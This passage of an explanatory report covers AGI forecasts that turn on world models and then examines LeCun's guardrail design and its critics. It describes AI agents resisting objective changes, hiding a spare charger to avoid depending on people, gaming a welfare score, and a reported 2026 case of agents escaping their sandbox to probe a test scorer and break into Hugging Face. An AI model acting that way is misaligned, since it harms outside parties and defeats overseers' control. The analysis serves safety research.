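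Both describe the same loss of control. Whether it matters for world models depends on what else a user needs. Someone who downloads RoboJEPA still needs a robot, and the 8-billion-parameter version takes several seconds to plan even on multiple AI chips. For now, those requirements limit misuse more than any rule about the weights does. The need for a robot would also leave some power with robot makers, who could refuse to sell or restrict the software their machines run. That protection would weaken as robots became cheaper and planning required less computing power, and it would not apply to a factory owner who already had the machines.

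## World-model routes in AI forecasts and scenarios

Most forecasters ask when researchers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive or economically valuable work. Fewer ask which method will produce it, although the best-measured trends come from language models.

### A new method as one camp's forecast

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, sorts experts into three groups and splits one of them in two.

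| Group | What AGI would take | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | Present designs, more computation, small improvements | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Paradigm-shift advocates, nearer end | Scaling plus targeted changes of design | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Paradigm-shift advocates, sceptical end | A new paradigm | 2050s or later |
| Economic sceptics | Their doubt is about how fast the economy changes | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

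LeCun is one of their main examples of a paradigm-shift advocate. They quote his October 2024 post saying that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", along with his warning that it could take much longer. A decade from that post is October 2034, about when the range for the nearer end begins and well before the 2050s. LeCun rejects language models as firmly as anyone in the group, but his central date is close to that of people who expect them to succeed.

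Language models wrote most of the first draft of the review, which the researchers directed, checked and revised. The review still contains some errors, such as describing LeCun as Meta's chief AI scientist, although he left in late 2025.

Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and scaling will continue, and they do not develop a scenario in which these stall. They also do not estimate when AGI would arrive if it turned out to require world models. They would judge whether language models suffice by how models from training runs costing $10 billion or more handle unfamiliar reasoning, cause and effect, and long tasks. Good results would strengthen the case for language models, but bad results would show only that something is missing, not whether a JEPA could supply it.

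The warning signs that Sarma and colleagues propose have a similar gap. They suggest that governments revise their longer timelines if AI completes several-week software projects on its own or automates more than half of AI research. A laboratory could build a robot that learns any household chore in an hour without either sign appearing. To cover the world-model route, a government would also need to track something like how many hours of practice a robot needs to learn an unfamiliar task.

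### A new method as an unknown

In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) study how AI might progress from human level to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms large groups of human experts at almost everything. They discuss what present methods lack but do not forecast when AGI will arrive. They separate "evolutions" of today's approach, which many researchers are already pursuing at scale, from "paradigm shifts", such as a completely new architecture. They call predicting such shifts and their effects "near impossible".

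Genewein and colleagues classify building reliable world models into agents as an evolution, and cite an early Dreamer agent and MuZero as examples. They also list a move to explicit representations of world models as a possible paradigm shift. World models could therefore be part of a forecastable trend if developers add them to language models, but nearly impossible to forecast if they replace language models.

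They also write that there is "relatively broad consensus" that today's recipe, which produces a model with fixed weights, is not enough for AGI. They cite no survey. If they are right, many others agree with LeCun that something is missing, but he differs from them in thinking that developers should replace language models instead of extending them.

Genewein and colleagues expect paradigm shifts to come when the current approach hits a ceiling. But investors were already backing world-model startups in 2026, while language models were still improving quickly.

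Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, treat world models as a source of training data for the current approach to AI. They suggest that simulators such as Genie 3 and Cosmos could supply practice that is slow and expensive to collect in the real world, so progress in world models would support the existing trend. They consider it plausible that AGI will emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They also note that the current approach could reach a dead end and force developers to return to an earlier branch of research, but they don't estimate how long that would take.

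### A new method as part of the trend

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI speeds up AI research. It divides progress into more computation and better algorithms, and attributes about half to each. It counts paradigm shifts as better algorithms, and its example is the switch from game-playing agents to language models. The scenario therefore needs no separate forecast for a new method, because the overall speed of research already includes such shifts.

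This has some justification, since past progress includes the invention of the transformer. But Genewein and colleagues point out that efficiency gains have come largely from many small changes, with few breakthroughs as large as the transformer. A rate of progress based mostly on small changes is little help in predicting when someone will find one particular missing idea.

In the scenario, coming up with new ideas is harder to automate than engineering. In January 2027, the leading AI is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, but its "research taste", which includes having inklings of new paradigms, only matches that of a 25th-percentile scientist at the leading company. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since stressed that, when they published, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and their median dates were somewhat later.

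### A plateau without a successor

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios based on how fast AI improves and how many organisations control it. In the Plateau scenario, language models run out of good data, agents learn to cheat the programs that check their work, and investment dries up. The models still make mistakes about basic physics, such as claiming that bowling balls float. Researchers fear that teaching agents real-world intuition will take even larger datasets.

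In 2027 the leading company makes a last attempt, using five times the computation of any public model. In one ending, the gains are modest and AI shares collapse. In the other, the attempt succeeds, and freely available versions lead to a wave of cybercrime. Neither ending includes a successor to language models.

That possibility deserves a separate scenario ending. A slump would give researchers a strong reason to try something else, and JEPA research could survive on little money because its training runs have been cheap so far. But it could also ruin startups with no product to sell, and collecting robot data would still be expensive.

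In the Plateau scenario, language models stall by late 2026, but that is when Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The Centre for Future Generations designed its scenarios for testing policy, and Plateau can still be used for that, though a planner would now have to start the slowdown later.

### Dates from supporters, rivals and surveys

| Forecaster | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | October 2024 | Human-level AI in "several years if not a decade", possibly much longer |
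| LeCun | April 2026 | Within five years, researchers might at best be convinced they are on a good path |
| Hassabis | Mid-2026 | About a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are missing |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | AI at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047 |
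| Metaculus, a forecasting website | Early 2026 | Median of about 2033 for AGI |

Hassabis's remark contains no date, but Negele and colleagues cite a 2024 statement of his in listing him among company leaders who have suggested that AGI could arrive within roughly two to five years. If he still holds that view, he thinks AGI could arrive soon but gives even odds that something important is missing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also thinks new ideas are needed. Transformer quotes him as describing 2020 to 2025 as the age of scaling and the present as "the age of research again, just with big computers".

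Median forecasts have changed a lot. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median date of 2060 for high-level machine intelligence, while those surveyed in 2023 gave 2047. The Metaculus median in 2020 was about 2070. But the 2023 survey also asked when AI would be able to automate all labour, and the median answer was 2116. That 69-year gap between the two answers is much larger than the one between RAND's scaling maximalists and its sceptics.

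In the RAND review, Sarma and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence inconsistently, in one place as outperforming humans at every task and in another as doing the work of most professions at least as well as a typical person.

The definition of AGI also determines how much world models matter to a forecast. One Metaculus question on AGI includes a physical test in which the system must assemble a scale model. Slow progress in robotics, where LeCun's case is strongest, could delay that milestone. If a forecast covers only office work and research, language models could meet its definition even if LeCun is right about robots.

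In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the experts thought it at least 81% likely that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter thought it at most 30% likely. Alpöge did part of the work on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, so people may dispute whether AI "solved" it, but the more doubtful quarter now looks too cautious about mathematics.

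These results don't show how much the forecast depends on the method, because someone who expects language models to succeed in 2047 gives the same answer as someone who expects a new method to succeed then. Forecasts based on computation have a similar limitation. One influential model compares the computation available for AI with that of the human brain. Its original median was around 2050, and analyses with newer data put it around 2030. But the model only estimates when enough computation will be available, and assumes that a method will exist to turn it into AGI.

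### Illustration 1: the chance of AGI by 2030

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 0.6 probability that language models suffice for AGI. If they do, she puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%. If they don't, she puts it at 10%. Then

P(AGI by 2030) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.34

Her total is 34%. If she lowered the probability that language models suffice to 0.5, the total would fall to 30%. If she became certain that they would not suffice, it would fall to 10%.

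A second forecaster is much more doubtful about language models and gives them only a 30% chance of succeeding. He agrees with her that the chance of AGI by 2030 is 50% if they succeed, but he puts it at 30% even if they fail, because he thinks researchers are close to a working alternative. His total is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.36, slightly higher than hers. A reader couldn't tell from the two totals that he is the more doubtful about language models.

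The example also shows that a missed date would do little to settle whether language models suffice. If 2030 passes without AGI, the first forecaster should lower her probability that they do from 60% to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.36), or about 45%. She would still have reason to prepare for language models to succeed later.

### Four branches

World models could replace language models, or the two could merge. Language models could also automate the research that finds their successor, or reach AGI first without one.

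| Branch | Date | Warning time | Existing chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| World models replace language models | Probably later than language-model trends suggest, with a wide range | Short if governments watch only language models | Mostly reusable, unless the method needs new hardware |
| The two merge | Close to language-model trends, or somewhat earlier | Moderate, with possible jumps | In full use |
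| Language models find the new method | Sooner than people would find it alone | Years of rising automation, then perhaps months | Run AI researchers first, then train the successor |
| Language models get there first | Late 2020s or early 2030s if scaling maximalists are right | A few years, with the best measurements | The main input, with many more needed |

If world models replace language models, the existing stock of chips could make the change abrupt. Companies that train language models use far more computation than RoboJEPA needed, so if a small world model suddenly proved capable of general work, they could train a far bigger version on chips they already had. Data might slow them down, since more computation alone would have improved RoboJEPA very little. The change would also be slower if the new method needed different hardware. The JEPA and Dreamer systems built so far run on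 ordinary AI chips, but Genewein and colleagues mention chips modelled on the brain and analogue computing as possibilities. Manufacturers would have to build that hardware first, which would give governments more warning, and today's data centres would lose some of their value.

The second branch has already begun in products such as Genie 4, where Gemini models help run the simulator. It is also hard to place in one of RAND's groups. Sarma and colleagues allow for "incremental architectural improvements" in the group that thinks scaling suffices, and for "targeted" innovations in the nearer paradigm-shift group. A Gemini model with a built-in world model could count as either, although the dates attached to the two groups are years apart. Tests designed for language models would still measure most of the progress, but might miss a sudden gain in physical skill.

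The third branch requires language models to be able to invent something better than themselves. Adam Marblestone of Convergent Research told Transformer that a scaled-up language model might invent a way for AI to keep learning after training, although he does not expect this soon. Others expect automated AI researchers within a year or two. Sarma and colleagues describe the opposing view that language models cannot make the conceptual leaps needed to invent a better architecture.

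Genewein and colleagues illustrate that worry with a thought experiment. A model trained only on science from before Newton would be very unlikely to work out general relativity, because it would lack ideas such as calculus. But an AI looking for a successor to language models would have more to build on, because papers on JEPA and Dreamer are already public. Negele and colleagues point out that AI research is also easier to automate than most work, because computers already record the experiments and can score the results. Companies keep the best evidence of this automation private, including records of who or what wrote their code, so outsiders could miss many of the warning signs.

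Forecasters can measure more in the fourth branch than in the others. The length of software tasks that agents can complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and Sarma and colleagues note signs that it has since grown faster. Experts cited by Negele and colleagues expect training runs of 10²⁹ operations before 2030, about 1,000 times the size of the largest in 2025. Negele and colleagues suggest that AI might automate AI research first, then other science, then most office work, and physical work last. In that case, an AI workforce could build world models for robots after AGI has arrived.

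### Illustration 2: ten years of research in six

Suppose the missing method needs ten years of research at today's pace. This number is invented too. Nothing changes for two years, and then AI doubles the pace. Eight years' worth of research remains, and researchers finish it in four:

2 + (10 − 2)/2 = 6 years

If research tripled in speed after two years, as it does in *AI 2027* by January 2027, the total would be 2 + 8/3, or about 4.7 years. Negele and colleagues cite a theoretical study that gives a 40% chance that automation could fit three years of AI progress into four months. At that speed, nine times today's pace, the total would be 2 + 8/9, or about 2.9 years.

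These figures apply the speed-up to the whole research process, including experiment time, which may be too generous for world models. Suppose half of the remaining work consists of robot trials that AI can't speed up, and AI doubles the pace of the other half. The total would be 2 + 4 + 4/2 = 8 years. Even if AI did its half instantly, the total would be 6 years. A laboratory could shorten the trials by running more robots at once, but it would have to buy them, and it would still have to wait for tests that depend on earlier results.

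Returns also diminish. In an example from *AI 2027*, the cost of training a GPT-4-class model might halve every year with human researchers. If research went 100 times faster, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before it reached hard limits.

### Whether a new paradigm means long timelines

AGI could need a new paradigm without being decades away. LeCun thinks it does need one but forecasts an earlier date, though he may be too optimistic. People often infer that a new paradigm would take decades, and RAND's groups reinforce this inference because the implied date gets later as the required change gets bigger.

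Changes of method in AI have been both fast and slow. Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, in the late 1950s. Researchers had largely turned to hand-written rules by 1971, and neural networks did not show their advantage at scale until 2012, more than fifty years after the perceptron. The transformer went from a research paper to ChatGPT in five years.

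So it matters whether the missing method has yet to be invented or already exists in an early form. LeCun proposed his planning agent in 2022, and Dreamer's predecessors are older. If one of these designs is right, the remaining work is to scale it, fix it and find enough data. The perceptron shows that this can also take decades, but it needed powerful computers that didn't exist yet. Those computers exist now, and a world model for robots would mainly need recordings.

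The better argument for long timelines is that AGI may need several advances that are still missing. An earlier edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Negele and colleagues cite, warned that AGI may need multiple paradigm shifts, and that these might take much longer than past experience suggests. If AGI needs three advances, and each has an independent 50% chance of arriving by 2035, the chance of all three by then is 0.5³, or 12.5%. Automated research would raise that chance by making the advances less independent, since whatever produced one quickly would probably help with the others.

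Research also tends to get harder as a field matures. Keeping computer chips improving at their long-run rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, according to a study cited by Genewein and colleagues. They estimate that the effective computation available for AI, which includes gains in efficiency, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company that could run one AI researcher today could run 18 for about the same cost in a little over a year. This would help only if AI could do the research, and even then, 18 researchers rarely work 18 times as fast as one.

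Doubts about language models are therefore a reason to consider AGI less likely in the next few years and to allow for a much wider range of dates, but they don't justify predicting a particular delay. This affects policy because Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments expecting deep learning to hit fundamental limits focus on narrow AI and avoid overpreparing. That advice depends on AGI being as far off as the 2050s, and a government could share LeCun's doubts without accepting that date.

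The years before a new method arrives could still be eventful. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. If that continued, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, even if language models gained no new abilities.

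## The proposal to make agents safe with built-in guardrails

LeCun expects the agents that replace language models to be safer as well as more capable. He thinks they will be safer because designers can give an objective-driven agent guardrail objectives, which are penalties or constraints that rule out harmful plans while the agent pursues its task.

### LeCun's argument, step by step

The argument appears in his 2022 paper and, more explicitly, in his slides for a lecture at MIT in July 2023, where LeCun describes guardrails as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". It has six steps:

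1. The agent can act only by searching for the actions whose predicted results best meet its objectives.
2. Those objectives include guardrails as well as the task. The planner applies the guardrails to every state it predicts and at every level of a hierarchical plan.
3. Neither learning nor outside interference can change the guardrails.
4. The agent therefore can't carry out a plan that breaks a guardrail, and nobody can talk it into doing so.
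5. Intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, so the agent won't develop one on its own.
6. Designers will find good objectives by trial and error, testing agents in sandboxes, which are closed computer environments that should keep an agent away from outside systems.

In the slides, LeCun writes that people who fear a robot takeover are projecting human nature onto machines, and that intelligence and a desire to dominate aren't linked even in humans. He compares designing objectives to making laws, which already guide the behavior of people and "superhuman entities", presumably companies and states. If criminals get hold of powerful AI, he expects the "Good Guys' AI police" to be better.

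He made similar points at an event in Seoul on 12 October 2026. He said that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets, according to iNews24's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026). He added that AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so no system could suddenly gain superhuman powers and rule humanity.

### What an explicit objective makes possible

Suppose a kitchen robot is holding a knife, and a visitor tells it that the blade is rubber and everyone in the room is an actor. If a language model controls the robot, developers trained its refusal to do dangerous things into the same weights that handle everything else, and a good enough story may get around that refusal. A guardrail that calculates the distance between the blade and the nearest person from camera images doesn't take the story as an input, so the story can't change its result.

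In Seoul, LeCun said users can still get around language models' safety rules with special prompts, and fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain the models fully, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026). He contrasted them with objective-driven systems, which would check safety constraints before acting. iNews24 quotes him as saying at the same event that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. His two statements about fine-tuning are compatible if he thinks it helps but leaves gaps.

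Engineers can also read an explicit objective and change it without retraining the agent, for example by raising the minimum distance from half a metre to a metre. After an accident, they can check the plan's guardrail score to find out whether the rule was too weak or the forecast was wrong.

Even one of LeCun's main critics values this separation. Byrnes (2023), who works on the safety of brain-like AI, wrote *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. In the discussion below the post, he says it helps to know which part of a system is the world model and which part judges plans, even if each is a mass of numbers nobody can interpret.

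In his slides, LeCun also applies his design to chatbots. A planner would search for a representation of an answer that scores low on cost functions for falsehood and toxicity, and a language model would then put the answer into words. He writes that minimising costs "gives guarantees", but the search can guarantee at most a low score. The answer will be true only if the cost function measures truth, and a developer who had such a function could also use it to reject false answers from an ordinary language model.

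### Gaps in the design itself

The fourth step doesn't hold for all of LeCun's 2022 design, because for familiar tasks his agent acts from its policy network without evaluating the costs. That network learns from plans that satisfied the guardrails, but its compliance is a trained habit, much like a language model's refusals. Designers could fix this by checking every habitual action against the guardrails, but that would make the agent slower.

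A guardrail in the form of a cost can also be outweighed by task costs. Suppose a robot carrying hot soup can either squeeze past a child or wait until the child has moved. Waiting has a cost of 30 because it makes dinner late. Squeezing past has a task cost of 2 and a guardrail cost of 20, a total of 22, so the robot squeezes past. If the designer raises the guardrail cost to 1,000, the robot waits. But then it also waits when there is only a 3% chance that a child will run into its path, because the quick route has an expected cost of 2 + 0.03 × 1,000 = 32. In a busy household, the robot may spend most of the evening waiting.

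In LeCun's slides, the planner can prepare for either the average case or the worst case. Planning for the worst case would rule out every route where a collision is possible, so the agent would wait even more.

The third and sixth steps are also in tension. Legislators amend laws that turn out badly, and people who engineer guardrails by trial and error have to change them after each failure. If people can change the guardrails, "immutable" can only mean that the agent can't, so the guardrails are only as secure as the system for updating them. And an agent has a reason to prevent a change to its objectives if it expects the change to raise its cost as measured by its current objectives.

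### Hunger, pain and curiosity

Byrnes first objects to the fifth step. He argues that control is useful for almost any goal, an idea that AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. He cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark about a robot that has to fetch coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". He doesn't claim that intelligence brings a desire to dominate.

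LeCun's 2022 paper suggests building hunger, pain and curiosity into the agent's fixed intrinsic cost. For a robot, hunger would be a low battery. Byrnes argues that if the robot predicts that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to sweet-talk them or to find a way to recharge without asking. Control over its surroundings would also reduce its pain if people might damage it, and let it satisfy its curiosity without permission if they might give it nothing new to do.

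A planner can arrive at such a plan by arithmetic. Suppose a robot predicts a 10% chance that its owner will refuse to recharge it, and its objectives assign a penalty of 100 to a flat battery. Relying on the owner has an expected penalty of 10. Hiding a spare charger removes the risk and has a penalty of only 3, for the effort, so the planner chooses this plan even though none of its objectives involves power over people.

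A designer could remove those three drives, but Byrnes replies that an agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and that useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, create the same incentive. One could also object that people feel hunger, pain and curiosity too, and can still be good colleagues if others treat them well. Byrnes answers that most people also care about others for their own sake. A person or agent without that concern may cooperate only while it is useful to them.

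The argument deserves more weight the further ahead the agent plans and the more its world model covers. A robot arm that predicts only what will happen to a cup over the next few seconds can't discover that its owner is an obstacle. But Byrnes is writing about AI that can do scientific research as well as people can. LeCun expects machines to eventually surpass humans in every field, so he can't answer the argument by pointing to the limits of today's robots.

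### A cost for human welfare

LeCun's paper suggests offsetting selfish drives by making the intrinsic cost fall when the agent is with people, receives praise or sees joy, and rise when it sees people in pain. The paper doesn't explain how to calculate any of these, so Byrnes works out one way and invites LeCun to correct him if LeCun meant something else.

In Byrnes's version, the robot records video and people score the frames from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with humans, nearby humans are experiencing joy, the robot is in human company, a human is praising it, and a human is in pain. Engineers take a weighted average of the scores, with pain counting negatively, and train a network, which Byrnes calls the Prosociality Score Model, to predict that average for any frame. They then freeze the network's weights and make it part of the intrinsic cost.

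He then imagines an AI that straps people into beds and gives them endless heroin until they are delirious and keep praising it. This scores highest on interaction, joy, company and praise, and lowest on pain. With equal weights, it could easily outscore an ordinary family dinner, where conversation slows and nobody praises the AI.

Byrnes presents this as one of a near-infinite number of odd cases, not as a prediction. He adds that a high score doesn't mean the AI will seek out the situation, just as he doesn't seek out heroin even though it would give him pleasure.

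One reader suggested that a better target would be how people today would judge a future if they had accurate information about it and nobody had manipulated them. Byrnes agrees that LeCun's proposal is easy to improve, but he claims that nobody, himself included, has written an intrinsic cost that gives strong reason to believe the resulting AI would be safe.

He thinks a solution probably exists, since something in the human brain makes most people care about others. He guesses that describing the brain's version of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of code. But nobody knows what those lines are, and he can't rule out that they would produce a kind person only after a childhood in a human body among other people.

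### Two networks facing unfamiliar cases

Two networks in this design have to evaluate situations unlike those in their training data. The Prosociality Score Model learns from labelled frames but must score whatever the agent sees later. The critic has to estimate the costs of untried plans after learning only from the intrinsic costs the agent has already incurred.

Either network can fail while the other works. If the score model is faulty, even a perfect critic would only predict the faulty score accurately. Byrnes relates this failure to outer alignment, which concerns whether the objective captures what the designers want. If the critic misjudges what the score would be after some unusual plan, a perfect score model would not help. Byrnes relates this failure to inner alignment, which concerns whether the agent's view of a plan matches the objective.

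The agent's search makes both failures more likely. In Byrnes's first example, an AI finds that films of happy people improve its score, starts making its own, and discovers that certain distorted textures score extraordinarily high. In his second, an AI that can invent new technology has an enormous range of plans to choose from. If the critic badly underestimates the cost of one strange plan, the search will tend to find it, and the AI will rate it as a brilliant solution.

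A designer could add a penalty for unfamiliar plans. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but the obvious versions would also stop the agent from learning new things or doing research. That may be acceptable for a warehouse robot, but it would defeat the purpose of an AI scientist.

LeCun's slides support part of this criticism. Their list of unsolved problems includes learning cost modules and preventing bad plans where the world model is uncertain.

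Another reader pointed out that in LeCun's design, the cost receives the agent's internal representation, not raw video. Byrnes accepts that this might make the first failure less severe, but people would then have to label lists of numbers that they can't read. The encoder that produces these numbers also keeps learning while the cost stays fixed. For example, the cost might use the seventh number in the list, which rises when someone nearby is distressed. After further training, that number might instead rise with the brightness of the room, and the unchanged cost would penalise the robot for opening the curtains. Byrnes says he is confused about how the design should handle this. Engineers could freeze the encoder, as Meta did for V-JEPA 2, but the robot then couldn't learn to recognise anything new.

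### How a search finds rare errors

Suppose that 0.1% of possible plans are harmful but the cost wrongly scores them as safe and more attractive than any good plan. An agent that picked one plan at random would have a 0.1% chance of choosing a harmful one. If it instead draws n plans independently and takes the best, it will choose a harmful plan whenever it meets one, and the chance of that is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

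This is 1% for 10 plans and 63% for 1,000 plans. The table also shows the result when errors are a hundred times rarer.

| Plans searched | 0.1% of plans are wrongly scored | 0.001% of plans are wrongly scored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 9.5% |

V-JEPA 2's planner compared 8,000 candidate actions before each movement, so the lower rows of the table are realistic. The figures cover only one decision. At the lower error rate, an agent that searches 1,000 plans for each of 100 separate decisions has a 63% chance of choosing a harmful plan at least once.

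Ordinary testing can miss such errors. If testers examine 1,000 random plans and 0.1% are wrongly scored, they have a 37% chance of finding none. For the rarer errors, the chance is 99%. Testers would do better to run the planner in a sandbox and see what it chooses, which is close to what LeCun recommends in his sixth step.

The risk is higher than the table suggests because a real search doesn't draw plans at random. V-JEPA 2's planner searches around its best guesses, so if one of them has a falsely good score, the next round concentrates on similar plans. Engineers can lower the risk by limiting the agent to actions that its training data covers well, as Meta did when it capped each movement at about 13 cm. A second guardrail would also help. If it independently passed only one in ten of the plans that the first one wrongly passed, the 63% would fall to 9.5%. But two networks trained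 on the same data would probably make many of the same mistakes.

The calculation applies to any system that picks the best of many candidates, including a language model that writes 1,000 answers and submits the highest-scoring one. LeCun's design plans by searching, so it is more exposed than a language model that writes a single answer.

### Leventov's altruism controller

Leventov's reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (May 2023), proposes changes to H-JEPA that might address Byrnes's objections. (H-JEPA here means LeCun's 2022 design, not the later system of that name.) Leventov also questions whether a completely obedient robot is desirable, since it would be dangerous in the hands of bad people. He suggests that an agent with mixed motives, like a person, might be safer.

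His main addition is an altruism controller, which records how much of a plan's appeal comes from helping people and how much from gaining things such as power or resources. The normal balance would depend on the task. A robot might reasonably choose its arm movements to save energy, but it should plan its day around the household's happiness. If helping people usually accounts for 80% of the appeal of a day's plan but only 15% of the appeal of a new one, the controller would send the new plan back to a higher level for review, or have the configurator change the settings of the module that proposes actions.

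That could catch the robot that hides a spare charger. It would be less useful against the heroin plan, because the faulty score model would attribute almost all of that plan's appeal to helping people. Leventov's controller would also react to completely new situations, so it might catch the heroin plan if it recognised the situation as new. He accepts that the controller might fail unexpectedly. If the robot can tamper with itself, he writes, "all bets are off", including for the supposedly immutable intrinsic cost.

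To address the two failures in unfamiliar situations, he suggests adding parts to the critic that check whether a plan is based on sound reasoning in fields such as ethics, psychology and physics. He concedes that people disagree about these fields and that the approach would require an enormous amount of new science.

Byrnes replied that he had no idea what code to write for this, "not even vaguely". Even if he ignored the disagreements and counted only one person's opinion, he couldn't see how to turn her idea of good philosophy or good game theory into part of a critic.

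Leventov responded in a second post by proposing to train the agent on examples from an "exemplary actor", a system built on a language model. This fits Marblestone's observation that language models pick up roughly normal human values from text. But it would make the safety of LeCun's design depend on language models, which he wants to replace.

### LeCun's answer and the incidents of 2026

LeCun is not known to have published a point-by-point reply to Byrnes. His MIT slides, which appeared about two months after the critique, give no formula for a guardrail. AMI Labs' main published system, the hierarchical planner of October 2026, has no intrinsic cost. In Seoul that month, LeCun said that building systems that check safety constraints before acting is not simple but that engineers can solve the problem, according to 金融界.

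Byrnes rejects this order of work. He compares it to a plan to breed a new intelligent species and work out later whether it will care about people. If researchers solve everything else first, they could publish instructions for building powerful, selfish AI before anyone knows how to build safe AI. LeCun argues in his slides that the underlying models must be open, which would make such instructions hard to withdraw.

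LeCun and Byrnes disagree partly about what happens when a guardrail fails. LeCun expects engineers to notice and fix the fault, as they do with jets. This works if early failures are small and the agent can't hide them or resist correction. Byrnes expects a capable agent with the wrong objectives to hide its failures and resist correction.

The first well-known failures of this kind occurred in the summer of 2026, in systems based on language models. In July, OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 1 October 2026). "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He blamed sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed", called the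 incidents "totally preventable" and said that many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity. In Seoul, he gave a similar explanation for recent AI-related attacks on South Korean financial firms. He also expects AI to favour defenders in the long run, because they have more resources and can share information more openly.

Others agree with part of this diagnosis. In *After months of 'hell,' an OpenAI safety researcher highlights critical steps*, Forlini (2026) reports that an OpenAI safety researcher described a wide divide between cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers. According to The Straits Times' *AI worms, 'major' incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told a conference in Dublin that developers should probably test new models in offline sandboxes first. But he called the incidents "early warning shots" from systems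 that "aren't that powerful yet".

About 225 researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter in October. They accept that the incidents can be seen as an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity, but call for better alignment as well as better containment, according to Boursorama's *IA*. They warn that without changes, future incidents will do far more damage to critical infrastructure.

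The agents probably did not do exactly what OpenAI had asked. OpenAI had given them a cybersecurity test and had not told them to attack another company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

If LeCun is right about the agents, the incidents are a warning for his own design too. An objective-driven agent with the same task and no guardrail against entering other people's computers would also look for the easiest way to get a good score, and that might mean breaking into Hugging Face. His sixth step also relies on sandboxes to make trial and error safe. If leading laboratories build sandboxes that agents can escape, trial and error becomes riskier with any kind of agent.

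### Force limits and consent

A guardrail against breaking into computers is hard to write because the same command can be routine maintenance on one machine and a crime on another, depending on who has given permission. The table compares guardrails by what an agent would need in order to apply them.

| Guardrail | What the agent needs | How engineers could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the gripper's force below 20 newtons | A force sensor | Press the gripper against a scale |
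| Keep a knife half a metre from people | A network that recognises knives and people | Measure distances, including odd cases such as a person under a blanket |
| Enter only authorised computers | A list of permissions, and judgement where the list is unclear | Compare its choices with the owners' wishes |
| Do no harm | Forecasts of injury, distress and loss, and a way to weigh them | Ask people, who will often disagree |
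| Act only with consent | A judgement of whether someone understood and agreed freely | Ask the person, whose answer may itself be in doubt |

LeCun makes a good case for the first kind of guardrail. His paper gives the examples of excessive force, dangerous heat and low energy reserves. A sensor can measure each of these, and a designer can set a limit for it. Engineers can also enforce such a limit outside the planner, with a circuit that cuts power to the motor, so that the limit still works when the world model is wrong. Much of what AMI Labs hopes to sell would benefit from these guardrails. In a chemical plant, for example, sensors already measure temperature and pressure.

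Recognising a person or a knife takes a learned network, which can fail in unfamiliar conditions. But engineers can check the network's output against a correct answer, so they can find errors and add training examples. LeCun has this sort of gradual improvement in mind.

Preventing harm does not ensure consent. Suppose a care robot helps a woman with dementia out of bed. A force limit can keep it from bruising her arm, but the predicted final state, with the woman standing beside the bed, may look the same whether she agreed or not. Consent depends on what she understood, what she said and whether anyone pressured her. A guardrail that scores predicted states can use this information only if the representation keeps it. A JEPA trained on video may well drop it, since the representation in one early version of H-JEPA left out even the robot's own arm.

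A designer could give this judgement to a language model, which has been trained on a great deal of writing about consent. The rule requiring consent could then be fixed and explicit, as LeCun proposes. But the language model would have to use what people say as evidence, so a relative who wanted the woman out of bed could falsely tell the robot that she had agreed.

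## Safety constraints tested in learned world models

The constraints researchers have tested in learned world models are much simpler than consent. An agent must not hit an obstacle, topple a block or spill a bag of sweets. But these experiments count how often an agent breaks an explicit rule, data that the dispute over guardrails has mostly lacked.

### A penalty with an adjustable weight

A fixed penalty is hard to set, as the robot carrying soup past a child showed. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, extended DreamerV3 so that training finds the weight. Their world model predicts a safety cost as well as a reward, and the training solves

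max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0: J_R − λ(J_C − b)

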